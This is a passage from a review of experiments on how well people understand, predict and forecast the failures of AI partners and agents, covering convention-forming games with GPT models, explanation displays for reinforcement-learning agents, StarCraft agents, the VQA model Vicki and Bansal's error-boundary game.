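Players and the system misunderstood each other even when players knew what the system needed. On average, about 14 of the 71 turns in a conversation involved a miscommunication. Players and the system never resolved about a fifth of these episodes, and in another quarter the players gave up on the original problem. People with more experience of cooperative games were misunderstood slightly more often, perhaps because they expected the AI to act like their usual partners, though Weitz and colleagues did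 not test that explanation. Because everyone lost, the study cannot show whether players with better mental models did better.

### Does the label "AI" change what people believe?

People may also judge a partner by whether they think it is a human or an AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020), 164 people played a word-association game. Those who believed their partner was human rated it as more intelligent, creative and likeable than those who believed it was an AI did, even though the two groups did not differ in how often they won or how many turns they took. A follow-up with 199 players, *Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction* (2021), found that the bias against AI partners depended on which agent people played with and on who led the exchange.

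In *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025), 20 participants each played 16 games, some with another person and some with GPT-4o, and the partner's label, "human" or "AI", was sometimes false. In each round, both players entered a word at the same time, trying to arrive at the same word without repeating any. Participants succeeded about equally often with either kind of partner, but took an average of 8.4 rounds with GPT-4o and 6.4 with a person. The label made no significant difference.

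People also played differently with GPT-4o, choosing words less closely related to their partner's previous word. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved towards people's words more than a human would, so people stayed near their own words and let it move closer to them. But when players chose whether their partner's strategy was to copy the other player, stay close to its own last word or aim for the middle, their answers did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and human partners. Players may have adjusted to GPT-4o's behaviour without being able to describe it. With so few participants and only three options, the questionnaire may also have missed real differences in what they believed.

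### Building a shared vocabulary with GPT-5

When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other, they usually settle on short names for them. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and GPT-5 would do the same. Partners looked at a grid of ten tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. One described a figure and the other tried to pick it out. Both then saw the correct answer and swapped roles. Over 50 rounds, each figure came up five times. The 109 student participants did not know whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

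Pairs of people improved from 81% correct in the first block of ten rounds to 93% in the last, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 models improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions shrank only from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%, although they reused slightly more of each other's wording as the game went on.

The difficulty may have arisen partly because people and GPT-5 saw the figures differently. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of the descriptions by pairs of people. Pairs of GPT-5 models relied mainly on geometry, and only 5% of their descriptions were purely analogical. People also tended to stick with a description that had just worked, whether their partner was a person or GPT-5. GPT-5 did the same with another copy of itself, but showed no significant tendency to do so with a human partner.

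After the last round, participants rated how helpful their partner had been, how well it had taken their perspective, how much it had used their shared history and how much it had adapted to them. They rated human partners higher than GPT-5 on all four. These ratings broadly match what the partners did, since games with GPT-5 were less accurate and it made less use of descriptions that had worked. Participants could usually tell whether their partner was an AI. Of those paired with GPT-5, 83% thought it was an AI, compared with 12% of those paired with a person.

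In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar match with GPT-5.2. Pairs chatted freely about pictures of baskets over four rounds, keeping the same roles. Pairs of people improved from 80% to over 90% correct. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by an average of about 15 percentage points a round, partly because the model sometimes described them in the wrong order. People in this group gave their lowest rating, 2.12 out of 5, to how much the collaboration had improved. AI partners averaged below 3 across the qualities rated, while human partners scored between 4.25 and 4.88 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability.

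The two experiments got different results when AI models worked together. Accuracy fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2 models but became almost perfect for pairs of GPT-5 models. The tasks differed in several ways, including whether partners swapped roles, so the results do not show that either model is generally good or bad at forming conventions. Both experiments also ran the models with little or no reasoning before each reply.

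Players' word choices sometimes show what they believe about their AI partner. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved picture puzzles by chat with GPT-4.1. Some adopted codes such as "ID16", which the model had introduced for the puzzle pieces, apparently because they thought it would understand a code better than a description. Even so, accuracy did not improve significantly over the four puzzles.

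To see how far style affected the results, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some people played with a version of GPT-5 instructed to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. Games with this version were slightly more accurate than games with ordinary GPT-5, but still much less accurate than games between two people. Overlap in wording did not rise significantly. Yet participants rated the new version higher on all four questions, and 59% thought it was human, compared with 12% for the ordinary version.

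Some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. Shorter messages are easier to use, and this version tended to keep descriptions that had worked. But all four ratings rose together, including those for perspective-taking and shared history, so players may have formed one general impression from a more natural style. Researchers could have separated that impression from knowledge of the agent by asking players before each round whether GPT-5 would pick the right figure.

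## Can people predict and explain an agent's moves in strategy games?

The WordBot survey recorded players' beliefs but not their predictions. Anderson and colleagues collected both in the tank game. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the fuller account of the experiment.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 of the participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. In these games, opposing players build up and command their forces at the same time. The researchers' own game had the same theme but paused for each decision.

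At every decision, the tank must attack one of four objects, which may be enemies or friends. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its friends do. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when it dies. A large fort offers more points than a small one but does more damage in return, so the agent must weigh points now against the chance to score later.

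### Reward bars and saliency maps

Over 30,000 practice games, the agent learned to estimate how many points each attack would eventually bring. Researchers write this estimate as Q(s, a), the value of action a in situation s. The trained agent always takes the action with the highest value.

A single number shows which attack the agent prefers but not why. Reward decomposition splits the number into a sum over types of reward, c:

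Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The tank agent had six types, which covered damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the remaining two types are zero:

| Type of reward | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +70 | +40 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +90 | +100 |
| Damaging friendly forts | −20 | −10 |
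| Damaging towns or cities | −10 | −15 |
| Total | 130 | 115 |

The agent attacks the large fort because 130 is more than 115. The reward bars plot each row, so a viewer can see that the large fort is ahead because of its damage points, even though the small fort is predicted to earn more points for destruction. Participants were told that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score.

During training, the agent adjusted each component after every move:

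Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The learning rate α, which was 0.1, controls how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, which was 0.9, makes later points count for less. Suppose the estimate for damaging enemy forts is 50, the agent earns 21 points, and its estimate for the next move is 40. The points earned and the discounted next estimate add up to 21 + 0.9 × 40 = 57, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 50 to 57, reaching 50.7.

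This way of learning left a flaw in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent made some random moves to explore, and the penalties for those that hit its own side became part of its estimates. It stopped moving at random after training, but the bars still showed heavy predicted losses from damaging friends, even for many attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia".

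Saliency maps show which parts of the situation affect an estimate. The software changes one property of one object, such as turning a large fort into a small one, and recalculates the estimate. If the estimate drops from 70 to 45, the saliency is 25 and the fort appears bright on the map for size. If changing the fort's health by 30% moves the estimate by only 4, the fort appears dark on the map for health. The five maps covered health, size, tanks, friend or enemy, and city or fort. They show how strongly a property affects the estimate, but not in which direction.

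One group of participants saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants saw the explanation of each move only after predicting that move, so it could help only with later predictions. The group with both displays could open a row of saliency maps for every type of reward, while the saliency group saw a single row, so comparing these two groups does not fully isolate the effect of adding reward bars.

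### Which moves did people get right?

Accuracy depended far more on the situation than on the display. The four decisions that at least 75% of the control group got right were 2, 3, 5 and 13. Decision 5 had only one enemy on the map, and nearly everyone in every group chose that enemy. Anyone who expected the agent to attack enemies would have got this decision right.

At least one group beat the 25% chance level at every decision except 4, 7, 10 and 12. At decisions 4 and 7, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly object, and many people expected the agent to deal with the tank. One wrote that it posed "the greatest threat" to the agent's allies. But the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, perhaps because none of its six types of reward covers them.

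Participants did worst on Decision 4 among these rescue situations. Anderson and colleagues report that 77% got it wrong and only 19 of 124 (15%) got it right. The other 8% or so may not have answered, since some participants ran out of time. Of the 19 who got it right, 68% had seen reward bars. One explained that destroying a fort would earn more points than destroying a tank.

At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone in the group with only reward bars got decision 10 wrong. If 30 people had guessed at random, the chance of all of them missing would be less than one in 5,000, so these participants had a wrong expectation of the agent. One of them picked the large fort with the lowest health. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the agent's own health mattered here, which the reward bars did not show.

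Everyone faced the situations in the same order, so harder situations later in the session may partly explain why participants' predictions did not improve. But their stated reasons also suggest that they made little use of what they had seen the agent do. In each group, participants referred to the agent's earlier actions in fewer than two of the 14 predictions on average, and to the current map in between 9 and 12. They seem largely to have judged each map afresh, by working out what a sensible tank would do.

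People can learn from a single surprising move when one simple fact explains it. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked 81 people whether an agent on a small grid would go up or down around some obstacles. The software made everyone's first prediction wrong by deciding afterwards which coloured objects were dangerous, and then kept to that choice. Of the participants who saw no explanations, 75% predicted the next route correctly and 70% the one after, compared with 90% and 95% of those who read a sentence naming the dangerous objects. The tank agent's choices depended on several quantities at once, so participants could learn much less from one surprising move.

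### Why can people describe an agent and still mispredict it?

Participants described the agent's method at the end, and those who had seen both displays scored significantly higher on the researchers' rubric than the control group (p = .005). But at decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both displays predicted the agent's moves least accurately and the control group most accurately.

Decision 6 shows how this can happen. A participant who had seen both displays reasoned that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health) and chose the wrong target. A control participant chose the right target, reasoning that it had the lowest health of all the enemies. The first answer is still the better general description of the agent, which usually prefers healthier enemies but departed from that preference here. Under the rubric, answers earned credit for describing the usual preference and lost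 points for saying that the agent picks off weak enemies.

A principle such as "prefers healthy enemies" describes a factor the agent considers, but predicting its moves also requires knowing how much weight it gives that factor relative to the others. In the table above, the large fort leads by 15 points. If the expected loss from damaging friendly forts rose from 20 to 40, the agent would attack the small fort instead. Someone could list every type of reward correctly and still fail to predict this change.

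The rubric also gave credit for knowledge that does little to help people predict which enemy the agent will attack. A person could score 75% by saying that the agent behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score and attacks enemies rather than friends. On a map with two enemies and two friends, someone who knew only this would have to guess which enemy the agent would attack.

Some of the advantage in describing the agent may have come from vocabulary that the displays supplied. Of the 46 people who said that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars, which showed predicted scores throughout the session. They could have learned this from the screen without being able to work out which target would score highest. But the displays also revealed some less obvious facts. Only eight people noticed the agent's exaggerated expectation of harming its friends, and all eight had seen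 reward bars. Of the 15 people who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps.

Saliency maps seem to give people little help in identifying an agent's goals. Across the whole tank experiment, people who saw them described the agent somewhat better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (p = .086). In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. They were right 22.5% of the time with SARFA, which highlights what matters for the agent's next action. This was the lowest score of any method tested.

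The group with both displays also had too much information to process. The four possible targets had six bars each, and each of these 24 bars had five saliency maps. Having both displays added more time to each decision than the sum of what each display added alone. Members of this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One said it was "confusing all around" to work out what mattered most. Some of their wrong predictions may therefore reflect the effort of using the displays more than a poor understanding of the agent.

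People who saw reward bars often tried to imagine the bars for each target and based their prediction on them. The two groups with reward bars did this in more than three of the 14 predictions on average, compared with one in the saliency group. The method is reasonable because the agent chooses the highest total, but it works only if the imagined bars are about the right height. These two groups had the highest accuracy at only five decisions, the same number as the saliency group.

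In the control group, people with more experience of strategy games tended to describe the agent better, but they were hardly better at predicting its moves. Gaming experience had a correlation of 0.44 with the description score and only 0.09 with the prediction score. Experienced players may know how to talk about tactics and goals without knowing what this agent will do.

All this evidence compares groups, so it does not show whether the individuals who described the agent best were also good at predicting it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) had 1,250 participants predict what an algorithm would do, and rated how well each person's mental model matched the algorithm's true objective. Those with a complete match, rated 3 out of 3, were right 97.5% of the time, and those rated 2 were right 90% of the time, so people who had the right model could usually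 apply it. But only 11% of participants were rated 2 or 3, and 8% got at least 80% of their predictions right with a model that matched poorly or not at all.

These results are consistent with those from the tank game. A person who knows an algorithm's full objective can often work out its next output, but people could get full marks on the tank rubric for four broad principles that leave many moves undecided. In both studies, people could also predict correctly for the wrong reason.

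### Predicting and explaining StarCraft II agents

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and train armies. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play a simplified version with four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. Their 120 online participants watched clips of the agent playing. Three of the four groups could also ask why it had taken an action or why it had not taken another. All participants then watched eight new ten-second clips and predicted the agent's next action after each.

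A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16. The group without explanations averaged 8.53. The highest-scoring group, which saw explanations that linked an action to its consequences, averaged 10.90. For example, participants in that group might be told that the agent built a supply depot to have more depots and so destroy more enemy units and buildings.

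Hardly anyone chose "I don't know". Counting it as a wrong answer changes each group's average by no more than 0.1 points, so the scores correspond to about 53% correct without explanations and 68% in the best group. The paper doesn't make clear whether participants chose between two actions or three, so guessing would have given 50% or 33%. If there were two, people who had only watched the agent learned almost nothing that helped them predict it.

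As in the tank game, experience made little difference. Participants' experience of StarCraft II did not correlate significantly with their prediction scores, perhaps because the simplified game differed from the usual one. Participants did slightly worse when the agent's behaviour combined patterns from different training clips than when it followed a pattern they had already seen.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied how people explain such an agent in their own words. Thirty participants watched the agent, predicted its next action and then wrote an explanation. Each did this eight times, producing 240 explanations. The researchers tagged the ideas in each explanation and found that people mostly mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of barracks or the health of the army. People also often referred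 to the agent's short-term objectives and overall goals.

The third most common kind of content was about time, especially what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers and attack. Psychologists call this structure an opportunity chain, in which one event enables another, which then causes a third. The agent needs the barracks to train soldiers for an attack, but the barracks do not cause the attack. Even participants who had seen no explanations from the agent used causal reasoning, so they had not simply copied it.

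Participants wrote each explanation on the same page as a prediction, which may have encouraged them to write about the future. The researchers also counted what the explanations contained but did not mark them for accuracy. A participant's statement that "they should keep attacking" while they have enough healthy marines could describe the agent's rule or the participant's own idea of good play. The 240 explanations therefore show how people reason about an agent, but not how well they understand it.

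The same paper reports a larger experiment in which 90 people again made predictions from video clips, choosing between three actions and "I don't know". Without explanations, they were right 62% of the time when the agent had to rescue a missing unit, but only 38% of the time when it fought an enemy, close to the 33% they would get by picking one of the three actions at random. With explanations that named the later action an agent was preparing for, accuracy rose to 80% for the rescue and 60% for the fight. The rescue may have been easier to predict because its steps have a more obvious order.

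### Do expert players predict better?

A more recent paper, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), tested eight people with far more experience of strategy games. Each had more than seven years' experience, and on average they had played such games for over 1,000 hours. The players studied agents in MicroRTS, a small strategy game built for research, and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps after a given situation.

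Each expert answered questions under two conditions. In the control condition, they could look back at earlier moments of the game and see scores for how much each feature had influenced the agent. In the other, they could not look back but saw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing how the number of one kind of unit affected the number of another. The experts gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the graphs and 4 out of 8 in the control condition.

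Zhang and colleagues describe this evidence as exploratory, and it rests on only 16 answers. If the graphs made no difference and the answers were independent, all four errors would still fall in the control condition about 4% of the time. The questions also asked what would happen in the game, which depends on the opponent as well as the agent. Even players with this much experience missed half the questions in the control condition, where they had only the game's history and the feature scores. Knowing how people play strategy games may not tell an expert how a trained agent plays them.

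The graphs also needed explaining. One showed a loop in which having more of either of two kinds of unit reduced the number of the other. An expert at first found this loop hard to understand, but with the experimenter's help recognised it as a trade-off in what the agent chose to produce.

### What is missing when people only watch?

In most of these experiments, people watched an agent without affecting what it did. In a full-size game, they may also miss much of what happens. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2018) gave ten pairs of StarCraft players a 16-minute replay and asked them to make sense of the decisions of a player they were told was an AI. Both players in the replay were human professionals, but participants generally believed they were watching an AI.

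The pairs spent between about 21 and 61 minutes studying the replay and listed between 11 and 65 decisions that they considered critical. Several pairs missed events that mattered to them. One participant was surprised to find that a player had been constructing an important building, and another complained that too much was happening to keep track of. Of the 202 questions that participants asked aloud, 73% were about what was happening and only 10% were about why a player had or had not done something. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, so these percentages may not be typical. People cannot learn from moves they do not notice, which may limit what they learn from watching complex agents.

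After-action review, a military debriefing method, can direct people's attention. A team asks what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to do differently next time. Researchers have adapted the method for assessing AI agents. Viewers of a replay would stop at chosen moments, write down what they expect the agent to do, watch the move and explain any difference before going on. Everyone would then consider the same decisions, and the reviewer would have a written record of where viewers' expectations were wrong.

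The tank experiment already included much of this structured review. Participants explained each prediction, answered questions about any misbehaviour they had noticed, and said at the end when the agent was likely to choose badly. Their predictions still did not improve, so a structured review may not be enough by itself. After each wrong prediction, a reviewer could also ask people to write down what they now believe about the agent, and then test the revised belief on a similar map.

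Even a well-structured review of a replay doesn't let people test their beliefs about an agent by acting on them, as they can in play. A player who suspects that the tank agent ignores enemy tanks could leave a friendly city exposed and see whether the agent defends it, while a viewer has to wait for that situation to appear. A player's moves also change the situations the agent meets. A player who always defends the cities may never see that the agent fails to defend them, and may go on believing that it would.

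However, players have less freedom to study the agent than people watching a replay. They have to attend to their own moves, often under time pressure, they can't pause or rewind, and they may see less of the map. A person could learn more from playing because they can experiment, or less because they are busy, but none of these studies directly compares playing with watching. Playing also does not guarantee sound judgement. Penney and colleagues describe earlier research in which experienced players ranked StarCraft programs after playing against them, and their ranking differed from the programs' order by win rate in AI competitions.

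A third scenario in the 90-person StarCraft II study came closest of these experiments to play with a partner. The agent controlled one part of a map, the participant was responsible for the other, and together they had to construct a series of buildings. But participants still watched video clips, and they were asked what they would do next instead of what the agent would do. They chose the correct action 46% of the time without explanations and 81% of the time with explanations that named the agent's later action. Participants could choose correctly by anticipating the agent or by knowing the order in which to construct the buildings. To distinguish between these, the researchers would have had to ask for the agent's next action too.

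## Can people forecast when an AI partner will fail?

People who rely on an AI partner sometimes need to know only whether its next move will be a mistake, not exactly what the move will be. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge on Vicki, their name for the model that tends to answer "2" to questions beginning "How many".

Vicki is a neural network from 2016 that answers typed questions about photographs by picking one of 1,000 possible answers. Its developers trained it on about 248,000 pairs of questions and images. It answered 62.2% of a standard set of test questions correctly, while people got 83.3% right. No published model did better at the time, though current models are far stronger.

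Many of Vicki's mistakes follow patterns. When asked the colour of a soda can, it may name the main colour of the picture, even if the picture contains no can. About half the time, it reaches its answer after processing only half the question. It cannot reply that a question makes no sense, so when asked the colour of a woman's shirt, it will name one even if there is no woman in the picture. It always gives the same answer to the same question about the same picture.

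In the failure-forecasting task, people saw a picture and a question and predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly. They did not see Vicki's answer, because if they had, they could have checked it against the picture. In the action-prediction task, they predicted which of the 1,000 answers on Vicki's list it would give.

### What newcomers expected

Chandrasekaran and colleagues first tested people who knew only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images. In the 2017 paper, 88 people made forecasts for 1,000 picture-question pairs and were right 59.88% of the time. They would have been right 61.52% of the time if they had always forecast success.

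The newcomers were too optimistic, expecting Vicki to succeed on 75.46% of the questions, about 14 percentage points above its actual success rate. They often expected it to get counting questions right, although it was poor at counting. When the researchers gave successes and failures equal weight, people's forecasts scored 54.24%, slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by always forecasting success. These figures imply that people forecast success on about 79% of the questions Vicki got right, but forecast failure on only about 30% of those it got wrong.

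Another 173 people tried to predict Vicki's exact answers and were right 24.81% of the time. Always choosing "yes", its most common answer, would have been right 15.79% of the time. The researchers paired 300 of the 1,000 questions with random pictures, which the questions usually did not fit. For those, people had to predict Vicki's answer even when no answer made sense.

### What fifty examples taught

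*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger set of experiments on whether people can learn to predict Vicki. Each of the 280 online workers answered for 100 pictures, the first 50 for training and the last 50 as the test.

During training, some workers learned immediately after each forecast whether Vicki had been right or, in the other task, what it had answered. They also saw a running score. Other workers went through the same training pictures without feedback. Nobody received feedback during the test.

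| Task | Baseline | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Vicki be right? | 58.29% (always "correct") | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| What exactly will Vicki answer? | 31.43% (its most popular answer to each question) | 21.27% | 51.11% |

Feedback added 13.09 points to the failure forecasts and 29.84 points to the predictions of exact answers. Workers without feedback fell short of the second baseline because they did not know which answers Vicki tended to give. They could not know, for example, that it usually answers "What time is it?" with a period such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. Workers with feedback learned these tendencies and beat the baseline by almost 20 points, so they must also have learned how its answers varied with the picture. Some noticed that it based its count of people on the general layout of the scene instead of counting carefully.

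The improvement in failure forecasts is harder to interpret, because each worker saw only one question. Suppose Vicki is right about "Is it raining?" for 90% of pictures and about "What time is it?" for 20%. Workers who always forecast success would average 55% across the two questions. Workers who learned from feedback which outcome was more common for their question, and always forecast that outcome, would score 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, an average of 85%. They would know how hard their question was for Vicki, but not which pictures Vicki would get wrong. The published baseline for failure forecasts does not rule this out, so some of the 13-point improvement may have come from learning how hard the question was.

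The feedback results also come from far fewer than 280 people, because the researchers divided the workers among many versions of the experiment. The 2017 paper reports the same averages and a total of 28 people for the comparisons with and without feedback across both tasks.

Using the same question for all 100 pictures made patterns easier to notice, as the researchers intended. They also limited the study to seven questions because every session needed a new worker who didn't already know Vicki. In ordinary use, someone might ask about the weather, then a colour, then a number, and would take a long time to see 50 examples of each. The newcomers in the earlier experiment faced varied questions but got no feedback. Neither experiment shows how quickly people learn about Vicki when the questions are mixed.

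Even so, these workers improved, while people who watched the tank agent make 14 varied decisions did not. The workers saw 50 pictures with the same question, so they had many more chances to see a habit repeated.

### Explanations and picture groups

Some workers also saw an explanation, either bars showing Vicki's confidence in its top five answers or one of two kinds of heat map showing which parts of the picture had influenced it. None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference to how well workers did on either task, whether or not they received feedback.

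The confidence bars probably contained too little information for workers to forecast Vicki's failures. A program that used only Vicki's confidence in its top answer predicted failures with 60% accuracy, barely above the 58.29% baseline. A small neural network that used the top five scores reached 61.43%, while one that used the scores for all 1,000 answers reached 81%. The five bars that workers saw therefore left out most of the useful warning signs in Vicki's output. The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

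In the 2017 paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained fourteen workers on groups of 4 to 16 pictures for which Vicki gave the same answer, and asked them to guess that answer. During training, these workers were right 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for workers who trained on single pictures. But when everyone was tested on single pictures, those who had trained on groups scored only 41.6%, while the others scored 51.1%. Looking for what several pictures had in common may have left workers unprepared to judge one picture alone. Easier training can therefore prepare people less well to predict an agent than practice on the harder task they will face later.

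### What makes failures learnable?

Vicki's workers had to find patterns in real photographs, where the researchers could not control how complicated the patterns were. Bansal and colleagues instead designed the AI's mistakes themselves, to study how people's learning depends on the error boundary and on the task.

*Parsimony* is how simple the error boundary is to describe. Imagine a medical classifier that makes mistakes only for young patients with low blood pressure. Its error boundary is:

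(age = young) ∧ (blood pressure = low)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each condition is called a literal, and literals joined by "and" form a conjunction, so this boundary has one conjunction of two literals. A more complex boundary adds another conjunction, joined by ∨, which means "or":

(age = old ∧ blood pressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

If the four combinations of age and blood pressure are equally common, the classifier now fails for half the old patients and half the young ones, and for half the patients with high blood pressure and half of those with low. A doctor has to consider age and blood pressure together, because looking at either alone will reveal no pattern in the failures.

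*Stochasticity* is how unreliably the boundary predicts the errors. If the classifier always fails for young patients with low blood pressure and never fails for anyone else, the boundary is non-stochastic. If it gets 10% of those patients right, the boundary is more stochastic. This can happen even when the AI does not behave randomly, because it may use information that the person cannot see, so two cases that look identical to the person get different results. Vicki always gives the same answer to the same question about the same picture, but its failures can look random to someone who does not notice the visual details that influence it.

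*Dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more possible boundaries. Three features with two values each allow 12 possible conjunctions of two literals, and five allow 40. As the number of features grows, a person who sees one surprising mistake has more possible explanations for it and needs more examples to rule out the wrong ones.

### Accepting or overriding as a forecast

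Bansal and colleagues tested these properties with a game in which workers inspect objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classifies each object as defective or not. The worker can accept Marvin's recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer instead.

Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The rule that decides which objects are defective is random, so workers cannot learn to inspect the objects themselves. They can earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. After each choice, they see the result and their reward.

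The researchers treated each choice to accept or override as evidence of what a worker believed, instead of asking for forecasts. They measured performance by total reward, and also compared the worker's reward in each round with that of an ideal player who knows exactly when Marvin errs. On average, the gap narrowed as the game went on, which suggests that workers were learning the error boundary.

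However, a choice to accept or override differs slightly from a forecast of success or failure. Accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right, since the gain of 4 cents is a quarter of the possible loss. A worker who thinks Marvin has a 70% chance of being right should therefore press "compute", even though success is the more likely outcome. A worker who dislikes taking risks might also press it at 85%. Both workers could appear to distrust Marvin even if their beliefs about it are accurate.

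One worker's choices show how learning can proceed in steps. Marvin was wrong on all small circles. After accepting a wrong recommendation for a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept trusting it on small blue ones. The worker learned about the blue ones only after several costly mistakes, and then made another mistake on a small red circle. After that, at around round 45, the worker consistently overrode Marvin on small circles of either colour. For much of the game, the worker seems to have held separate beliefs about small red and small blue circles, when a single belief about small circles would have been enough.

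### Which boundaries did workers learn?

Each version of the game had 25 workers. Some features may be easier to notice than others, so workers in the same version got equivalent rules for Marvin's errors with different colours, shapes or sizes. Teams of workers and Marvin scored higher when the errors followed one conjunction, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features increased.

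When the boundary had just one conjunction, scores rose as the researchers added literals to it, even though this made the description longer. Added literals make the errors more specific, since "small red circles" covers fewer kinds of object than "circles". A worker who learns the longer rule therefore has less reason to override Marvin on other objects.

To test stochasticity, the researchers varied the chance of an error for objects inside and outside the boundary. The average rewards in this table follow from those chances and the game's payoffs:

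| Chance of error outside the boundary | Chance of error inside it | Average reward for accepting outside | Average reward for accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In all four versions, the best strategy is to accept outside the boundary and compute inside it. The share of workers who chose the best action rose to 100% over time in the first three versions but stayed close to 50% in the last.

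Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to learn a boundary when errors occur on both sides of it. That is plausible, because a worker in the last version sees Marvin fail on objects it usually gets right, and may look for a pattern in chance errors. But the rewards also differed. Accepting Marvin's recommendation outside the boundary earned an average of 1 cent in the last version, compared with 4 cents in the others, and carried a 15% risk of losing 16 cents. A cautious worker who knew the boundary perfectly might still have chosen to compute. Asking workers for the probability of an error would have separated what they knew from how much risk they were willing to take.

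The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless participants. This probably also removed some who had tried to learn the boundary and failed, so these results may overstate how well a typical worker learns.

If a system's errors are unrelated to anything people can see, people can learn how often it fails but not which case it will get wrong next. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) examined this situation with an automated system that classified vessels and made errors at random.

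The game's payoffs show roughly how much a learnable error boundary is worth. Suppose one AI is right on 90 of 100 objects, and its ten errors are on small circles, which it always gets wrong. A worker who knows this accepts only the other 90 recommendations and earns $3.60. Another AI is right on 92 objects, but its eight errors are scattered at random. The worker can do no better than accept all its recommendations, earning $3.68 from the correct ones and losing $1.28 on the others, for a total of $2.40. The AI with scattered errors would have to be right on 98 objects for the worker to earn $3.60. This comparison is extreme, but it shows why Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider the error boundary as well as accuracy when choosing between models.

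### Simple rules that people do not notice

A short rule can still be hard to discover. The workers in Marvin's game knew that the objects differed in features such as colour, shape and size, so they knew roughly which features to check. Someone who uses a real AI system may never think of the feature that predicts its failures.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* proposes that an algorithm must meet three conditions for people to predict it. The concept behind its behaviour must come readily to mind and form a single idea, and people must apply that concept in the same way as the algorithm. Participants looked at political posts ranked by an algorithm that the researchers did not describe, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Across 25 algorithms, participants did best when all three conditions held, and their accuracy was close to chance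 when one or more failed. Some algorithms based on language models were easy to predict, while some that just counted certain words were not.

The second condition resembles parsimony, and the third resembles low stochasticity from the person's point of view. Bansal and colleagues' three properties do not cover the first condition. For example, an AI that fails on every question with two commas has a parsimonious, non-stochastic error boundary, but few people would think to count commas.

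The experiment tested whether people could predict what an algorithm would do, not when it would fail, and failures may be harder to predict. When a classifier separates cats from dogs accurately, a person can predict most of its answers by looking at the animals, but this method doesn't work when the classifier makes a mistake. To forecast mistakes, the person also needs an idea of what goes wrong, such as "it fails on dogs in the dark", that is easy to think of and apply. Newcomers to Vicki had no such idea, which may be why they missed most of its failures.

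*Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors conference paper from July 2026, starts from the view that a team's performance depends on the AI's accuracy and on people's ability to detect its errors and understand its behaviour. It notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. Marvin's game therefore remains important evidence, although it used simple coloured shapes and participants who could not judge the answers themselves. A doctor or programmer can often spot a wrong answer from their own knowledge, even if they did not expect the AI to fail.

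### When an update moves the errors

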